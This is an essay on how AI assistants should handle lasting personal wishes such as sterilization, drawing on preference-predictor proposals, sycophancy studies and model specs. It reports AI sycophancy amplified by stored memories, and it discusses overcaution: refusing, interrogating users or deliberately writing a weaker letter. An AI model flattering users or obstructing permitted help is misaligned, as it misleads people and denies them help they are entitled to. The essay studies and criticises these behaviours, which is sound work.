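Doctors sometimes have to work out what patients want without being able to ask them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives guess a patient's wishes only slightly better than chance.

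An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use surveys to estimate what people of a similar age and background would choose. Earp and colleagues propose a personalized version, called a P4, which would be a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Doctors could ask it what she would probably choose, how strongly she would feel about it, and how much say she would want her family to have. Nobody had built such a system when Earp and colleagues wrote their proposal. Even a modest improvement on relatives' guesses would help a patient who can't speak.

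Ruth can speak for herself, but some writers would use a P4 even for competent patients like her. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, quotes Schwan's (2024) suggestion that a P4 might "help justify overruling a capacitated patient's decision" when there is good reason to think that the decision conflicts with the patient's more fundamental commitments. Such conflicts do occur. A man who has written for years about wanting to see his daughter grow up might refuse a simple operation in a moment of despair, and a P4 could alert a busy doctor to the conflict.

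Overruling him would require much more confidence in the P4. Suppose that patients' decisions match their deeper commitments 95% of the time, that a P4's predictions do so 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In yes-or-no decisions, the prediction will differ from the patient's decision in 23 of 100 cases, and the patient will be right in 19 of those. When the two differ, the patient is more likely to be wrong only if the P4 is more accurate than the patient.

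It would be hard to show that a P4 was that accurate. Researchers would naturally test it against what competent people say they want, which counts every disagreement as the P4's mistake. They could use later regret as the standard instead, but a patient can regret a choice that was right for her when she made it.

A P4 may also be biased toward old wishes, because most of its training text will be old. Carmen's P4 would be trained on ten years of emails about wanting children and only two weeks of emails about not wanting them, so it would probably predict that she still wants them. Her doctor would learn only that she had changed her mind, which she could have told him herself. Earp and colleagues partly address this problem by saying that developers should honor a patient's request to leave out old posts that no longer reflect her views.

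### Villiger's dilemma

Ruth might want a P4's advice about whether she would enjoy being a mother. Villiger argues that it couldn't give her what she needs, even if it were unbiased and drew correct conclusions from its data. That data might include how often she watches baby videos and what she writes about her friends' children. But the P4 can't use these facts to predict whether she would enjoy motherhood without a general rule that connects the two.

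The rule could come from other people. If women who watch few baby videos tend to enjoy motherhood less, the P4 could predict that Ruth would too. That prediction is about motherhood, but it depends on what other women valued. The rule could also come from Ruth's own past. If she has usually got more out of the jobs and trips she wrote about most warmly, the P4 could apply the same pattern to what she writes about children. That prediction uses her own values, but only about other things. Villiger asks how she should decide if the two predictions conflict.

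One reply is that a prediction needs only to be accurate. A doctor can use data from strangers to estimate Ruth's risk of a shellfish allergy, and she would be foolish to ignore the estimate because the data came from other people. If a P4 had correctly predicted how 95 of 100 women very like her felt about motherhood, she should take its forecast just as seriously.

Villiger answers that even an accurate forecast wouldn't let Ruth know what it is like to be the mother she might become. Nor would it show her how much weight to give that mother's values compared with her present ones, which is an ethical question. Villiger is right, but the forecast could still be useful. Pettigrew's method for averaging present and future values requires an estimate of how Ruth would come to rate motherhood, and an accurate P4 could supply it.

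The reply runs into more trouble over how anyone would know the forecast was accurate. Researchers can check predictions about motherhood only on women who became mothers, most of whom wanted to. Suppose that 95 of the 100 mothers in a test had wanted children, and that the P4 is right about those 95 and wrong about the other five. It would be 95% accurate but useless to Ruth. Villiger's worry about other people's values then becomes a practical worry about whether those people are enough like Ruth.

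The dilemma is less serious when predicting whether Ruth will regret sterilization, because she has already described a childless life in her emails and diaries, and the P4 could use her own values about living that way.

### Simulated future selves

In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that personalized simulations could show people how their lives might unfold under different conditions. They accept that we don't yet know whether this is technically possible. Villiger considers one version, in which developers would alter a digital copy of Ruth as if it had become a parent, and Ruth would chat with it to get to know the person she might become.

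Villiger thinks an accurate copy is far out of reach, partly because the effect of parenthood depends on the particular child. Even a good copy would only imitate a woman who had been through motherhood. Ruth might learn more from a real mother who had once felt as she does. The Future You platform lets people explore possible futures by chatting with an AI system, but its developers emphasize that it does not accurately predict anyone's future self.

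A simulation could still prompt Ruth to think about something she had overlooked, such as who would help her after an operation at 70. But she might mistake a vivid story for evidence. A language model can portray a contented mother or a regretful one equally well. If developers ran the simulation 100 times and got 70 contented mothers, that would reflect the model's training and the developers' instructions, not a 70% chance that Ruth would be content.

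### When an assistant's agreement produces stability

A prediction can also come true because it changes the person it is about. Villiger takes this point from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin and illustrates it with Netflix. If Netflix keeps recommending one kind of film, a viewer may come to like it, and the predictions then become more accurate because her taste has changed to match them.

An assistant could affect Ruth in a similar way. Suppose she tells it in January that she is leaning against having children. It agrees, stores a note that she is childfree, and brings this up whenever she asks about money, holidays or her sister's baby. By December she has repeated the view forty times, and the assistant tells her her wish has been very stable. But she might have wavered if it had not agreed with her every time.

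Constant agreement from an assistant can make a long record weaker evidence that a wish will last. Using the invented figures for settled and unsettled people, suppose that this agreement cuts the yearly rate at which unsettled people change their minds from 20% to 10%. Someone who has held the wish for five years then has a 62% chance of being settled, rather than 74%. If the agreement then stops, her chance of keeping the wish for ten more years is 60%, rather than 70%.

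Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models, including the now-old GPT-4o, affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an automated check of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. An assistant may therefore drop a warning about regret too easily if Ruth objects to it. Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in tests on relationship advice.

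Memory tends to make models more agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that sycophancy increased most when models had a stored profile of the user, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that profiles increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models it covers, by between 0.3 and 21 percentage points, but that adding a long analytical conversation with no personal content did not. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds more sycophancy with memory systems than with ordinary chat history, and attributes much of it to the step that turns conversations into stored notes.

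A note that Ruth is childfree may be especially likely to have this effect. *PersistBench* (2026) describes models that repeat a user's stored beliefs and flatter their identity even when the question is open-ended, and being childfree can be both a belief and an identity. However, the benchmark's test memories contain false or extreme views, so a milder note might have less effect.

### Whether agreement changes what people think

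Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI system. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic system rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, telling people that the reply came from an AI system did not reduce these effects.

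Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI system before deciding. The system gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they hadn't. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

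Both results can be right because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering system with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering system with none. An agreeable assistant may still tell people things they hadn't considered, and users may discount some of its praise. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their system more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together but still didn't drive them apart. But their tasks were brief, and none involved a wish someone had discussed with the same assistant for months.

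*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging system. People with the sycophantic system were not significantly more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, but they were more certain than those with the challenging one. This counts against the idea that an AI's agreement steadily makes people more certain, at least over three weeks with a system that had no memory of earlier chats.

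In the study, people with the sycophantic system became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, which points to a less direct risk. If Ruth takes her doubts to an agreeable assistant instead of her sister, she may be no more certain than before, but her wish will have faced less disagreement. Her record would be just as long but weaker evidence that the wish is robust. What she told people before she began discussing the subject with an assistant, or told people who disagreed with her, would be better evidence than forty similar chats.

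## How much help an AI assistant should give

Ruth's assistant can't tell how settled her wish is, but it still has to answer her. She has asked it to find a surgeon and help her write to one. Doing this gives it a much smaller role in the operation than the surgeon's.

### How an assistant differs from a surgeon

An assistant usually informs people and drafts things for them. If it writes Ruth a poor letter, she can throw it away. Even if she sends it, a surgeon still has to see her, explain the operation and agree to perform it. This favors helping her, because other people can catch a mistake before it does permanent harm.

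Suppose that 1,000 women ask for such a letter and 50 of them are not choosing voluntarily. If the assistant writes every letter and surgeons notice the problem in 80% of the 50 cases, 10 women will have an operation they didn't choose. If the assistant questions everyone first, it might turn away half of the 50, along with 5% of the other 950. Five women would then have an operation they didn't choose, and about 48 women who were choosing freely would be refused a letter. But a woman who is turned away can write her own letter, and a husband who is pressuring his wife can write it for her. The refusals might therefore prevent few unwanted operations and mostly burden women who find it hard to write to doctors.

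A well-written letter could also make the surgeon less careful. If surgeons mistake fluent writing for careful thought and notice only 60% of the 50 cases, 20 women instead of 10 will have an operation they didn't choose. The assistant should therefore put what Ruth has told it into good English without making her sound surer than she is.

Unlike a surgeon, the assistant can't see Ruth or make sure she is alone. That is a reason for caution, especially when nobody else will see her before the harm occurs.

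The assistant also applies one policy to millions of people, whereas a surgeon with odd views about motherhood affects a few hundred patients. If a million people ask an assistant about sterilization, and it has been trained to add a sentence that discourages 1% of them, 10,000 people may give up on the operation. A sentence that makes the operation sound too attractive could do as much damage. This reach is a reason to be careful about slant, but not to refuse, because refusing would affect just as many people.

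Many people take personal matters to chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, which came to roughly 340 million of the about 18 billion messages users were sending each week by mid-2025. Many people also act on the advice. In a British trial with 2,302 participants (Luettgau et al., 2025), some people discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, though it brought no lasting gain in well-being over casual conversation. People may overstate how far they follow advice, and most of this advice was presumably easier to act on than a suggestion to have surgery.

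### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the choice is theirs. Claude should also care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic. The constitution doesn't treat refusal as automatically safe, and it counts needless warnings and too many clarifying questions as faults.

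Askell and Carlsmith also list factors that should make a possible harm count for more or less. Ruth's consent, the surgeon's more direct role and the wide availability of the same information all favor helping her. The permanence of the operation and her possible vulnerability favor caution. They don't give these factors fixed weights, because they generally prefer judgment to rules. They are stricter about what Claude does itself, and don't want it to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even at a user's request. A tattoo is hard to reverse, but one that Owen wants isn't a harm, so this restriction needn't stop Claude from booking it.

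OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as an attempt to help models use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

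According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user reflect. But it shouldn't act as if the user had already made a choice that it only expects them to make later. Under this rule, an assistant could tell Ruth that some women regret sterilization, but it couldn't refuse to write her letter because it expects her to want children one day.

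Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email looks like one of them, since the sender will probably calm down by morning and loses little by waiting. Ruth's case is different because she probably won't feel differently even after a year.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy as a reason for models to follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply, even when some people would dislike the result. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgment. In Ruth's case, both approaches seem to lead the model to inform her, mention any concern and write the letter. Actual models may do worse. Askell and Carlsmith admit that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they describe.

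### Serving the present wish

The rival view to the stability argument holds that a competent, informed and voluntary choice is enough, so an assistant should do what Ruth asks. She is an adult, the operation is legal, and the assistant's role is closer to a librarian's than a surgeon's. Librarians aren't expected to ask how long a reader has wanted a book about sterilization. Serving people's own wishes also reduces the risk that one company's idea of a good life will influence millions of users.

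The assistant cannot verify that Ruth is competent and free from pressure. This matters little for a letter, because a surgeon will check both. It matters more when an assistant can spend money or sign something before anyone else has checked.

People also don't always ask for what they want. Suppose a woman asks for a surgeon who can sterilize her now and reverse it when she is ready for children. She probably wants an IUD, and an assistant that just sent her a list of surgeons would be taking her request too literally.

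### Steering toward what is best for the user

An assistant could instead try to work out which choice would make Ruth's life go best. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes AI-powered "choice engines" that would do something like this. A person tells the engine about herself and what she cares about, and it recommends one or more options. Sunstein thinks such engines could help people who lack information or have biases such as present bias, which is giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. For example, a buyer with present bias might refuse to pay $800 more for a car that would save her $8,000 in fuel over ten years.

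Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. An engine that only offers a menu may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before a worker can choose a pension plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one might block that choice. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because different people care about different things.

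A choice engine could help Ruth by asking whether she has given birth and whether her partner is keener on the operation than she is, then estimating the chance of regret for women like her. It could also ask how she has got on with other contraceptives, which made the biggest difference in the earlier calculation of whether a 12% chance of regret was acceptable.

However, recommending a contraceptive is harder than recommending a car. The car buyer already accepts that $8,000 is worth more than $800, so the engine can show her that she is making a mistake by her own standards. There is no agreed way to compare a childless life with motherhood. If the engine showed Ruth an IUD marked "Best For You", its developers would have made that comparison for her, perhaps without noticing. Present bias also doesn't explain a wish that has lasted twelve years very well, though it might explain why someone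 skips a consultation about alternatives to get the surgery over with.

Some of Sunstein's own evidence suggests that warnings can affect the wrong people. Calorie labels and graphic warnings on sugary drinks seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. People in one large sample would have paid about $1 on average not to see the drink warnings. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 women who ask about sterilization have thought about it carefully and 100 have not. If a warning about regret deters 4% of the careful women and 2% of the others, it deters 36 careful women and only 2 of the others. A developer who saw only the total of 38 might think the warning was working.

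Sunstein's remedy is to target help at the people who need it. But an assistant would first have to identify them, and it knows much less about Ruth than her surgeon can find out. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could exploit people's biases. For example, a fertility clinic might pay to have an assistant mention egg freezing to every woman who asks about sterilization.

Still, no assistant can entirely avoid steering people. It has to list some option first, and if it always starts with the IUD, more women will probably ask their doctors about IUDs.

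### Reasoning together

The assistant could take a middle course and help Ruth think without deciding for her. It would then have to know which of her values to start from, as the philosopher Lang explains in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025). Lang imagines a personalized adviser that separately models the user as she is and the person she wants to be, and gives whatever advice seems likely to bring her closer to being that person.

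Suppose a user has told this adviser that she wants to be a vegetarian. While staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish, she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she doesn't see herself that way. The adviser could "chase the horizon" by following whatever values she holds now, or "drop anchor" by holding to the values she started with. Always following her present values would indulge every lapse, but always holding to the old ones would never let her change her mind. Lang calls this the anchoring problem.

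Her reply has three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may still hold the old value and be making excuses because it is hard to live by. If she says she never cared about being a vegetarian, the adviser was probably wrong about her, and if she says she no longer cares, she has probably changed. But people making excuses say these things too. Guilt may be a sign that she still holds the old value, but it isn't proof. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he was right to help him.

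Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser asks what has changed, points out inconsistencies and explains its doubts, and the user responds. She doesn't have to defend her new values, only the claim that they have changed. The more sudden, important and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser may expect. If it is still unclear whether her values have changed, the adviser keeps its existing model of her until it learns more. Lang says the adviser shouldn't veto her decision or coerce her.

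Under this standard, Carmen would have a lot to explain, because she wanted children for ten years and has been certain that she wants none for only two weeks. If her explanation is unconvincing, she loses little as long as the adviser only keeps an old note that she would like children. But if it also refuses to write her letter, she has to persuade a machine before she can see a surgeon, which in effect gives the machine a veto. Lang's burden of proof is reasonable for changing a stored profile, but it shouldn't be a condition for getting help.

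Some people also can't explain what they want, even when they are right about it. Kerstin, the Swedish woman whose gynecologist urged her to have a child, could only say that she didn't feel like it. He talked her into motherhood, and a persuasive assistant could have done the same. Lang accepts that people may not always be able to find a reason for a change in themselves, and that they may trust a machine too much about their own values. He suggests that advisers should, by default, show restraint in trying to influence people.

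Co-reasoning therefore works best when the user can end it at any time. A question is useful if the answer could improve the assistant's help and she can still get help without answering. Requiring her to give the right answer before the assistant will help is obstructive.

### Information about sterilization

If a woman asks how surgeons remove the fallopian tubes and whether the operation can be reversed, the assistant should answer without asking for evidence that she has consistently wanted the operation. She may be a nursing student or a patient's sister. If she is considering the operation herself, accurate information will help her decide, however long she has been thinking about it.

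A good answer would explain that surgeons can't put the tubes back and that IVF may still be possible. If she asks about regret, the assistant should try to give a figure for women like her. For a childless woman of 27, the 6% from the large American study is a better starting point than the one in five for young women in general.

The assistant can usefully ask whether she wants to compare the surgery with an IUD or a vasectomy. Asking how long she has felt this way isn't useful, because the facts about surgery are the same whatever she says. She might also reasonably suspect that the assistant will tell her less if she gives the wrong answer.

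### A letter asking for the operation

The assistant shouldn't require evidence of stability before it writes Ruth's letter either. But her surgeon may well want to know how long she has wanted the operation, so the assistant can ask whether she would like to mention it. If she says twelve years, the assistant should include that in the letter. If she decided last Tuesday, it can ask what led her to decide and suggest that she request a consultation before asking for a surgery date. If she would rather not say, it should write the letter anyway.

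The most useful question may be "Is there anything you'd like to discuss with the surgeon alone?" If Ruth's boyfriend is reading over her shoulder, asking whether he is pressuring her could make things worse. The assistant could offer everyone a line requesting private time with the surgeon, so that including it wouldn't suggest anything was wrong.

If the assistant has a concern, it should say so once and then write the letter as well as it can. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to do a worse job on purpose while implying that it is doing its best. If the assistant openly refused, Ruth could argue with it or ask another assistant. But if she unknowingly sent a weak letter and the surgeon turned her down, she might never learn why.

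### A tattoo booking late at night

Owen has given an AI agent access to his calendar and bank card. At 1:30 in the morning he tells it to book a tattoo studio's first opening, which is at ten the same morning and requires a nonrefundable $100 deposit. The agent would be spending his money, which goes beyond informing him or drafting something.

The assistant still has no good reason to ask how long Owen has wanted the tattoo. No study has shown that people who have wanted one for three months regret it less than people who have wanted one for three weeks. Being drunk or high roughly triples the odds of regret, but the time of night is weak evidence that Owen is either, since he may work night shifts. The tattooist will also have a chance to notice before starting.

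A useful question would be, "This slot has a $100 deposit you can't get back, but you can cancel Saturday's for free. Which would you like?" It gives Owen information he may not have had and an easy way to change his mind. "Are you sure?" gives him no new information, and he would probably click "yes" whether he was drunk or sober. If his messages are hard to follow, the agent could offer to wait until he wakes up, as long as it tells him it hasn't booked anything yet.

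Some people won't want their agents to ask at all. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's update lets users override its principle that models should control and communicate side effects, such as an unexpected charge. Owen could also do the opposite and tell his agent in advance never to pay a deposit between midnight and 8 a.m. If he then demands the booking at 1:30 a.m., the agent should probably follow the earlier instruction, because he gave it for this situation and will only have to wait until 8 a.m. The case would be different if he had told it five years ago never to let him get a tattoo.

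### A stored history that contradicts the request

Carmen asks for a letter requesting sterilization, but her assistant has notes from the spring about baby names and schools. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how a model should use memories to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Carmen's request today should therefore take priority over those notes.

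The notes are still a reason to ask Carmen something that the assistant needn't ask Ruth. They may be wrong, perhaps because her sister used the laptop. Or Carmen may have changed her mind, or be in a crisis. Only she can say which. In the study of simulated users, models did much better once the user had stated the change.

Asking "In April you were choosing baby names, so what happened?" could be cruel if she has had a miscarriage, and dangerous if a violent partner is reading. "Has anything changed recently that you'd like me to take into account?" gives her the same chance to explain and doesn't reveal what the assistant has stored. If she says that her partner left two weeks ago, the assistant can suggest an IUD for now and offer to write a letter that asks about both. It can also ask whether she wants to correct the old notes, so that she doesn't have to explain herself again next month.

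Developers can test whether such a question is fair by reversing the case. Suppose the notes record that Carmen never wants children, and today she asks for help finding an IVF clinic. Having a child is at least as hard to undo as sterilization. If the assistant congratulates her on IVF but asks what has changed when she wants sterilization, it is assuming that only the choice not to have children needs explaining.

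### Why a lasting wish for self-harm is different

Some people tell an assistant that for years they have wanted to hurt themselves or die. The stability argument gives the assistant no reason to help them act on that wish, however long it has lasted.

A long record of wanting to die is weak evidence of a settled choice when an illness could have kept the wish going. Depression can last for years or keep returning, and the wish may fade with effective treatment. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not go on to die by suicide, so even a very strong wish to die often passes. Ten years of wanting to die is a reason to get someone better care quickly. The argument can't rely on its premise about regret either. Nobody can look back on their own death, so the absence of later regret would not be evidence that the choice was right.

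The assistant also can't assess the person's competence. Someone can write clearly and calmly while an illness makes every future look hopeless, and a clinician may need several meetings to recognize this. Under the threshold from the earlier discussion of voluntariness, the possible harm is so great that a helper would need to be nearly certain, and a chat can't provide that certainty. Ruth's letter was fairly safe because a surgeon would see her before anything permanent happened, but here there may be nobody to catch a mistake. Countries that allow assisted dying require clinicians to assess the person, and an assistant can't replace them.

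In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) used self-harm instructions as an example of a direct conflict between empowering a user and preventing harm. Models were to follow instructions except in certain categories that called for a refusal or a safer answer. Askell and Carlsmith accept that people may take serious risks with their own lives, but the severity of this harm, its permanence and the person's likely vulnerability count heavily against helping.

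The assistant should refuse to help with the act but keep talking to the person. It should ask directly whether they are in immediate danger and, if so, urge them to call emergency services. It can also suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and help them contact someone they trust. A person who has had these thoughts for years has probably heard such advice before, and may feel dismissed if the assistant offers nothing else. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained to recommend professional help by rote could come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The assistant can also ask what has helped the person through earlier crises, since they may know a good deal about that.
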